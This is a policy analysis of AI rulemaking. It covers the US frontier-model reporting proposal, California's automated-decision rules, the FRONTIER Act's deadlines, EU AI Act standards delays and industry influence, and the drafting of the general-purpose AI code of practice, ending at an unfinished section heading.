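The federal government has come closest to a binding rule on frontier models with a proposal by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the department to collect information from frontier developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. The Bureau published its proposal on 11 September 2024. A company that planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 operations would have had to notify the Bureau each quarter and then answer questions about its security, its ownership of the model weights and its safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The Bureau expected the rule to cover at most about 15 companies.

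The proposal would have required only reports and would not have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The Bureau took comments for just 30 days, until 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 101 days after comments closed, and the Bureau never issued a final rule.

The change of president explains this outcome better than obstruction by developers does. The Bureau spent more than ten months preparing a proposal and published it eight weeks before an election, so it had little time to finish. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and a later administration could have continued the work. But no statute required the rule, so nobody could sue the Bureau for abandoning it.

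### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency did finish its rules, but in a much reduced form. In 2020, the state's voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency and told it to write rules on several subjects, including people's right to opt out of automated decisions by businesses. The rules were due by July 2022. The agency released an early draft in November 2023 and began the formal procedure a year later. That procedure follows state law instead of section 553, but the main steps are similar.

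Business groups objected to the cost. Some legislators said the agency was exceeding its powers, and in April 2025 Governor Newsom urged it to narrow the rules. The agency revised them in May, and its board adopted them in July. The state office that checks regulations approved them in September, more than three years after the deadline.

| Question | Proposal, November 2024 | Final rules, 2025 |
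|---|---|---|
| Which technology do the rules cover? | Technology that makes a decision, or whose output is a key factor in a person's decision | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a person's decision |
| Which uses do they cover? | Important decisions about people, some tracking of workers and the public, targeted advertising, and training some systems | Important decisions about finance, housing, education, jobs and healthcare |
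| When must businesses comply? | When the rules take effect | By January 2027 |

An employer might use software to rank job applicants and then have a manager interview the top ten. The proposed rules would have covered this employer because the ranking was a key factor in the decision. Under the final version, the employer is exempt if the manager understands the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to overrule it. Those conditions may do little to protect applicants ranked eleventh or lower, because the manager may never look at them closely.

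Khari Johnson reported for the news site CalMatters in 2025 that the agency's staff expected the revision to cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and to leave out 90% of the businesses the proposal had covered. A business still has to tell people when it uses a covered system and usually let them opt out. But most of the saving came from covering fewer businesses, which takes protection away from the people affected by the decisions of the businesses left out. A cheaper form or a longer deadline would have reduced the cost without that loss.

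### What the FRONTIER Act asks an agency to do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. That month, Trahan instead published a summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not appeared by 29 November. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the House by then, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts an "uphill battle" over AI legislation, partly because Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry.

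The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still the most detailed federal plan for turning a frontier safety statute into rules. It divides developers into three tiers. Its financial tests cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the computing threshold as 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
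|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold | A public report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework that the developer must follow, and a yearly outside audit of whether it does |
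| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A licensed verifier, who judges whether the framework is good enough |

A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. A research company could spend $12 billion on a model before selling anything and still have only the duties of the lowest tier. He would let either revenue or spending bring a developer into the top tier.

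Section 3 assigns the rule-writing to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to issue three rules under section 553. The first would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The second would set out how to license and oversee verifiers, including how to keep them independent of the AI industry. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require a new public report or explanation.

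The Under Secretary would have to review the framework rule at least once a year, but would have to revise it only if he or she thought that necessary or appropriate. Yearly review suits a fast-moving technology, and King praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. But a revision would normally need another round of notice and comment. If that took longer than a year, the next review would begin before the last revision had taken effect.

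According to the summary, frameworks must meet the minimum requirements in the Under Secretary's rule. The bill's section on frameworks omits this requirement. It lists what a framework must cover and sets fines for breaches of "this section". A developer whose framework covered the whole list but fell short of the rule could therefore argue that no fine applied. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide this question without deferring to the agency, so the sponsors would do well to add the requirement to that section.

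### Thresholds that can only go up

The Under Secretary may also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and must consider every two years whether to do so. The bill says the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. But it doesn't let the Under Secretary lower them, even if smaller models become dangerous.

Suppose a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations can help someone build a biological weapon, and better training methods then cut the computing power needed by two-thirds. The next developer could build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations. That model would fall below the law's computing threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it. King wants the official to be able to raise or lower the threshold, and suggests also covering any model that scores high enough on tests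 for dangerous capabilities.

One argument for the restriction is that it assures smaller companies that an official cannot extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it focuses on a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the tiers already protect small companies by giving them few duties. Congress could also let the official lower only the computing threshold, or set a minimum for it. As written, the review every two years gives developers a regular opportunity to argue for a narrower law, with no equal opportunity for anyone to argue for a wider one.

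### Can an agency do this in 180 days?

The bill's duties would start at different times, and some would depend on the agency's work.

| Time | What happens | Does it depend on the agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model | No |
| 180 days | The three rules and a confidential channel for incident reports are due | Yes |
| 1 year | Large developers must have a published framework and an outside auditor | No |
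| 1 year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence | Very large developers must have hired a licensed verifier | Yes |

The White House can normally take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one. Two full reviews would use up the entire 180-day deadline, leaving no time to draft the rule or read comments. A 60-day comment period would bring the total to 240 days. The official could meet the deadline only if the White House moved quickly and the staff were ready on the first day.

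An earlier draft of the bill, from June 2026, authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The July bill instead relies on an office that does not yet exist and authorises no money for it. The bill does allow fees, but these may cover only the cost of registering developers.

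Past rules took longer as well. The Commerce Department's reporting proposal took more than ten months to draft, and it was simpler than any of the three rules. California's formal rulemaking on automated decisions took ten months, after a year of work on the early draft. A statutory deadline doesn't ensure that rules arrive on time. By July 2013, three years after the Dodd-Frank Act reformed financial regulation, regulators had missed about 60% of the rulemaking deadlines that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would allow only 90 days for its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

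Even 180 days is long compared with the time between models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and two successors by the end of that year. By June 2026 it was introducing GPT-5.6 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A rule that named particular tests could be out of date before it took effect. An agency could instead regulate how developers choose and justify their tests. Such a rule would last longer but leave developers more room to choose easy tests.

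A late framework rule would do limited harm, because large developers would still have to publish and follow a framework after one year. A late licensing rule would do much more harm, because it would delay the requirement for very large developers to have a verifier. If the rule arrived on time and the first verifier got a licence six months later, these developers would need a verifier two years after enactment. If the rule took seven years, like the average workplace standard, they would not need one for eight and a half years. The bill sets no final date, so a slow rulemaking would most benefit the companies with the most to lose from outside verification.

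Officials who rush to meet a deadline might leave important comments unanswered, and a court could then send the rule back to the agency. They might also copy what the largest developers already do, since those companies could supply a finished text. Such a rule would be easy to comply with but might change very little.

### What can be done about a missed deadline

Under the 1946 Act, a court can order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The court can set a timetable but cannot decide what the rule says. The advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the workplace safety agency in 1993 for a stricter limit on a metal compound that causes lung cancer. A federal appeals court found the agency's delay unreasonable in 2002, and the agency issued the rule in 2006. A clear deadline in the statute would make a suit easier to win. But the person suing must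 also show an injury, which is hard if the feared catastrophe has not happened. A company waiting to apply for a verifier's licence might have a better chance than an advocacy group.

An agency can sometimes avoid the delay by issuing an interim rule, which takes effect immediately, and taking comments afterwards. Section 553 permits this for "good cause", but courts interpret the exception narrowly and rarely accept an agency's own lateness as a reason. Congress could expressly authorise interim rules in the statute, which would reduce the legal risk.

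When an agency skips procedure to act quickly, its decision may not last. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which do not require notice and comment, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned the legal basis and a customer sued. The department dropped the controls by the end of the month.

Congress can also write a strict provision that applies automatically if the agency is late. In 1984, it banned the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land from set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. Companies that would normally have benefited from delay now needed the standards on time. The FRONTIER Act could similarly require very large developers to hire a verifier within 18 months and include a few basic conditions for independence that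 would apply if the licensing rule was late.

Companies must be able to meet an automatic provision. If no competent verifier existed after 18 months, developers would be in breach through no fault of their own, and Congress would face pressure to postpone the duty, as the EU did when its technical standards were late. A milder default, such as requiring the best available outside assessment, would be easier to defend.

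Late rules can also delay enforcement. After California's privacy agency missed its 2022 deadline for an earlier set of rules, the state's Chamber of Commerce persuaded a trial court to postpone enforcement until a year after the agency finished them. An appeals court reversed that decision in February 2024, but by then enforcement against businesses had been delayed by several months.

The effects of a missed federal deadline would depend partly on whether state laws still applied in the meantime. In a press release that Capitol Releases reproduced, one supporter of the FRONTIER Act asked Congress not to displace state laws "until their federal replacements are ready".

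## Leaving the standards to industry committees, and the delay that followed in the EU

The EU's AI Act leaves the technical detail of its rules for high-risk systems to private standards bodies, whereas an American agency writes its own rules and defends them in court. Many of the experts on the standards bodies' committees work for companies that will have to comply. The bodies repeatedly missed deadlines, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

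The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. A law on toys or lifts sets the safety requirements, and engineers write standards that explain how to meet them. Legislators then don't have to settle technical questions they know little about. The standards bodies can also revise a standard without waiting for Parliament to amend the law, and companies can follow one European standard instead of a different one in each country.

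The AI Act asks these committees to make judgments about fundamental rights as well as technical ones. It requires the risk left in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" and training data to be sufficiently representative, but it gives no figures. Suppose recruitment software recommends 30 of every 100 male applicants and 24 of every 100 female applicants. Engineers can decide how to measure the gap, but parliaments and courts usually decide whether a gap of six points is discriminatory. *Bias baked in*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), cites two academics who found that the Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

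According to the article *Standardised bias?*, the standards bodies can either settle such questions themselves, although they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or look for a consensus that may not exist.

If a committee cannot agree on a figure, it can prescribe a procedure instead. In the recruitment example, the standard might require the company to measure the gap, record it and consider remedies, without setting a maximum. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the AI committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

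### How the committee makes a standard

The two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations of national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The Commission later asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Experts who want to help write a standard apply through a national organisation and join a working group.

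The table traces the progress of EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to complete the procedure. The standard covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to keep its systems compliant. The dates come mainly from the Digital Policy Alert database, CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) acts as secretariat.

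| Step | What happens | Dates for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission names the subjects and sets a deadline | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Working draft | Experts write and revise the text | Until autumn 2025 |
| Enquiry | National organisations invite public comments on the draft | Closed 22 January 2026 |
| Comment resolution | The working group answers the comments and revises the text | First half of 2026 |
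| Formal vote | National organisations approve or reject the final text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard | July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission reviews the standard and cites it in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law only after the last step, which the Commission can refuse to take.

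A company has the most influence over a standard at the working draft stage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it as the starting text. If the committee accepts much of it, the company will have little to change when the standard becomes law.

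Experts work by consensus, which in standards bodies means that no important group still objects on a point of substance. This keeps a majority from ignoring minorities, including small companies and consumer groups, but it also lets a few persistent objectors prolong the work. In December 2025, the working group on risk management was still going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft.

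Anyone in a member country may comment during the public enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards organisation. A harmonised standard must also contain an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law, so readers can check which legal duties it is meant to cover. But the earlier drafts are confidential, and the enquiry begins only after the experts have made most of their choices.

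### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

| Whom they represented | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
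| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the sample. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. The multinationals Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees there.

The sample is incomplete, since the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts took part, and people who advertise their work on LinkedIn may not be typical. The consultants are also hard to classify because they do not have to disclose their clients publicly. Some may represent large technology companies and others small ones.

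The Commission's account of the committee's membership has changed. In January 2025, it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that most participants came from industry. By February 2026, it was citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The committee's membership may have changed, or the two sources may have counted different people. Some of the independents could be consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as industry. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them.

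A headcount is also a poor measure of who writes the standards. An officer from one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the drafts and at most five wrote them. A company that pays one employee to draft full time may have more influence than ten people who attend meetings when they can.

### Who votes, and who pays

National organisations cast the formal votes, after agreeing a position with their members. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these organisations and argue for the same position in each. One experienced participant described people from seven countries who gave similar opinions and all turned out to have "the same line manager".

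Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Heads of delegation must present the nationally agreed position even if their employer prefers another, but they help form that position and can argue for it more or less strongly in the committee.

Experts or their employers normally pay for their time and travel, and national organisations often charge membership fees. These costs are small for a large technology company. The EU subsidises four associations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, but none of them has a vote. Their average yearly grants range from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and have to cover standards on every subject, from machinery to medical devices.

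Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and collecting her members' comments was a full-time job. She saw some advantage in keeping technical detail out of legislation, which would otherwise become even more complex, but she objected to letting private organisations with a financial interest in the result make decisions about fundamental rights. Another participant from a non-profit organisation said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

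These groups still have some influence. ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer association ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

The Commission thinks a large role for industry is reasonable because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected a proposal to hold the standards committees to the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to apply them, but it doesn't explain why the public isn't allowed to know who employs the committee members.

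### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took this complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions and can recommend changes but not order them. The group asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the working documents to be made public. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025.

Campaigners cited two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice to argue that the process of writing harmonised standards should be open, as well as the standards themselves. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, partly because the Commission monitors how the standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards.

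The Commission replied on 13 February 2026 that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes are not yet law. It added that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, because they sell their standards. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, but the Commission said it held no list of the experts' employers. The committee's platform shows only which national organisation appointed each expert.

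European Commission officials can see a draft change and ask for a correction. The public can read the final standard but cannot find out which company proposed a weaker test, or compare the standard with earlier versions as they could with the amendments to California's SB 1047.

In April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to meet her staff and discuss whether it could legally demand more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). On 27 November, she asked it to make their development of AI standards more transparent, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The first standard had come into force six weeks earlier.

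### How the dates slipped

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the experts began work on requirements that legislators were still negotiating.

| When | Expected date for the standards |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | April 2025 |
| Early 2025 | August 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | Some time in 2026 |
| Mid-2025, in a new request | August 2026 |
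| October 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, gives the April 2025 and August 2026 deadlines. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* gives the August 2025 date, and Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, recorded that it slipped into 2026. Under the original Act, the main high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had almost no time to adapt their systems even if the committee had met its last formal deadline.

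The secretariat gave three reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Smith added that the Commission wanted standards on subjects with no established technical practice. In November 2025, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

Other evidence supports this explanation. James Davenport, head of the working group writing the standards on data and bias, asked for help with them in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The line in his outline on how to measure bias reads "help welcomed". The AI standards were also not unusually slow. According to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), a European standard takes about six years on average, and the Commission had allowed less than two. Smith points out that the revision of a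 European cement standard had gone on for more than a decade.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees nevertheless suspected large technology companies of delaying the work on purpose. Their best example is a dispute over quality management. American companies wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard whose editor worked for Microsoft. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with how an organisation is run, while the AI Act regulates products. The disagreement delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

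The AI Act also covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation, which might include a missed commercial opportunity. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a hospital software company could have treated an expensive safety check as a risk to its profits and weighed it against the danger to patients. The Commission agreed that the international standard was unsuitable, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead.

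This is weak evidence of deliberate delay. Adopting the existing standard would have been fastest, and a company that sells worldwide has reason to want one standard everywhere. The companies probably wanted an easier standard rather than a later one. Other experts' resistance caused the year's delay, but it also kept the standard closer to the law.

The Commission's checks on whether the standards were good enough also added work. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Later that year they sent back the cybersecurity draft, and the experts had to rewrite much of it.

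### The decision to speed up

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the full working groups would then give final comments. If national organisations approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote.

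The measures weakened consensus in both places. Most experts in a working group would react to a text that a few colleagues had completed, instead of writing it together. A group chosen from active participants could favour large companies, which can more easily keep their experts active for years. The boards did not name the group's members in their statement.

Skipping the vote also delays the response to comments from the enquiry. Normally the working group must deal with them before national organisations vote on the final text. Under the October decision, it would consider them for the next version of the standard. If a consumer group noticed that an accuracy test ignored older users, the first version could still become law with that flaw.

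CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry would stay open to everyone and that they had consulted the four subsidised associations. Both bodies called the measures temporary and said they had to balance inclusiveness against the need to deliver standards on time. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith reports "heated debates" among the experts over working methods and participation rules, and sees a conflict between meeting the deadline and reaching broad agreement on sound standards.

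The first standard, EN 18286, did not need the shortcut, since CEN's catalogue records a formal vote on it. The decision mattered more for the drafts that were furthest behind. In December 2025, the experts working on datasets and bias still had no complete working draft, and the editors of the conformity assessment standard had just restarted work.

### What companies could use by December 2026

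On 2 December 2026, the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) still described EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard under the Act. EN 18286 appears to have been the only standard giving a presumption of conformity by then. The standards bodies had aimed to have the whole set ready by the end of that month.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard, which corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, as a framework for governing, documenting and maintaining high-risk systems. A company that follows it when building recruitment software can presume that its management system is adequate, but not that the software is accurate enough or that the training data represent the applicants. The standards that cover accuracy and training data are still unfinished.

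Companies can legally show that a system meets the Act's requirements without using a harmonised standard, but they then have to work out for themselves what the requirements mean, and a regulator may disagree. This uncertainty was the main argument for postponing the law.

### From late standards to a late law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have made the start of the high-risk duties depend on the standards. For the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable support existed. For AI in regulated products, the period would have been twelve months. Even if the support was not ready, the duties would have begun by 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for products.

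Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had to agree before 2 August 2026, or the original duties would start for the listed uses without any harmonised standard in force. Negotiators reached a deal in May. According to the official text from the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

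| What the rules cover | Original start | Start under the Omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators stopped tying the duties' start dates to the standards and fixed the dates instead. Companies now know when to be ready, and the committee can no longer postpone the duties by being late. But the fixed dates are the latest ones in the Commission's proposal. If the standards had been ready by January 2027, the proposal could have brought the duties for listed uses into force that summer. Under the final law, those duties start in December 2027, even if the standards are ready earlier.

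The Omnibus also took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to regulated products. Requirements for AI in machines such as industrial robots will instead come through the EU's machinery regulation, which the Omnibus amended. Manufacturers argued that two overlapping laws on one machine would cost more without making it safer. Siemens was among the main supporters of the change, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, which relays a report by Politico. Other manufacturers and some governments also wanted the exemption, so Siemens' support does not show that the company secured it.

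### Did only the timing change?

The preamble to the Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) presents the amendments as a way to make the law workable "without reducing the level of protection". Some lawyers read the delay the same way. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* tells companies that the underlying duties "have not changed" and advises them to use the extra time to prepare.

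Civil society groups opposed the delay to the AI Act from the start. In November 2025, more than a hundred of them, along with trade unions, called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms a historic rollback of people's rights. They objected to both the delay and the changes to privacy law. If a biased system rejects someone for a loan in early 2027, a duty that begins that December does not help them.

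Article 111 extends the delay for some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its provider significantly changes its design afterwards. Under the original timetable, recruitment software launched in March 2027 would have had to meet the requirements at launch. Under the Omnibus, it can stay on sale after December 2027 without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. Separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities.

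Software that changes often may soon lose the exemption. But the exemption still gives a company a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the system safer. If the company does this, a later deadline exempts its system from the rules rather than just delaying them.

The machinery exemption also goes beyond delay, because it changes which law applies. Protection may be just as strong if the rules under the machinery regulation are as demanding as the AI Act's, but no one can compare them until the machinery rules are out. Given this exemption and the narrower definition of a safety component, the claim that the Omnibus left protection intact is too strong. It is closer to the truth for the listed uses, whose requirements will mostly be the same when they finally apply.

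### What a company gains from a late standard

Companies' incentive to finish a standard on time depends on whether their legal duties start without it. If the duties start anyway, delay hurts the companies that must comply, because they have to design their own tests and risk having a regulator reject them. Under the AI Act, a provider of biometric systems must also hire an outside assessor if no harmonised standard exists, while a provider that follows one may assess itself. Smith describes a similar problem with radio equipment, where late cybersecurity standards forced nearly all manufacturers to plan for expensive outside assessments. These companies have good reason to send their best experts to the standards committees and finish quickly.

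The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have reversed this incentive. Each month of delay in the standards would have postponed the duties by a month, up to the final dates, so a company could have postponed its own duties by raising objections in a working group.

The fixed dates removed that automatic reward, but companies have now seen legislators postpone the law because the standards were late. Suppose compliance would cost a company €1 million a month, and a late standard raises the chance of another one-year postponement by 20 percentage points. The late standard would then save the company an average of €2.4 million. The company gains overall if preparing without a standard would cost it less than that.

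Not every company would make that calculation. A start-up without its own lawyers may need the standard to understand its duties, and a firm that has already adapted its products would rather its competitors did the same. Customers may also insist on compliance. Large companies that have not yet adapted are best placed to benefit from delay, since they can withstand the uncertainty and pay the experts who attend the meetings.

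None of this shows that any expert has stalled the AI standards on purpose. An engineer may object to a draft because its test is poor, and the objection may also suit the engineer's employer. Other committee members can seldom tell which reason matters more, and the public cannot see who objected. Publishing each expert's employer and the reasons for major changes would make stalling riskier without excluding any experts.

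Deadlines for each round of comments, which JTC 21 adopted in November 2025, could also help. They limit how long an argument can last but not how many comments a company can submit, so the committee also needs enough staff to sort the serious comments from the rest.

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation for all European standards. According to Eversheds Sutherland, it would set clearer deadlines, allow more use of alternative technical specifications and cut the average time for a standard from about six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to approve it. Four years would still be about twice as long as the Commission originally gave JTC 21.

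## Negotiating a code of practice with the developers

The EU could not wait for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, because the AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025 and the committees had written nothing that covered them. Developers can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in about ten months after consulting the developers and several hundred other organisations. Signing the code is voluntary, and the largest developers used that freedom to bargain over its contents.

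### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI and had no special rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add such rules. Its text would have required developers of foundation models, then the usual name for general-purpose models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

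In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such rules. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish basic information about each model and face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the danger comes from how people use a model, and they feared that strict rules would stop European companies from catching up with American ones. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. Members of Parliament objected that the whole burden would fall on businesses that build products on a model and cannot inspect or change it.

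The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 56, the AI Office must help draw up codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties.

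Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, says the December deal severely watered down the binding duties. That is fair if the deal is compared with Parliament's text. But the three governments did not get self-regulation either, since the duties are binding and the Commission can fine a provider that breaches them. The deal left open details such as which tests a developer must run, so the same dispute resumed over the code.

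### How the experts drafted the code

In September 2024, the Commission appointed thirteen experts to lead four working groups. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. The Commission says nearly a thousand participants took part. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a thousand expressed interest and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

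Model providers attended separate workshops with the experts. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations joined large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or comment in writing during a meeting. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

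The Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that everyone involved could take part equally and use the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The Act offers a better defence, because it lets the AI Office invite all providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Commission included groups it was not legally required to include. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

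Organisations with more staff still had an advantage when meetings were open. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. Many civil society groups had one or two people to cover the whole process. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice, which made it harder for these groups to plan.

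The consultants who supported the AI Office also had links to developers. One of them, the French firm Wavestone, received a partner award from Microsoft while it was working on the code. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these links in June 2025, according to Euronews (2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants mostly organised meetings, but they also summarised written comments for the drafters, and it is easy to leave an inconvenient point out of a summary.

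The final stage was the least open. Participants sent their last comments at the end of March 2025, and the experts then worked in private until July. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. When the code appeared, Dawn reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the text.

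### What changed in the safety chapter

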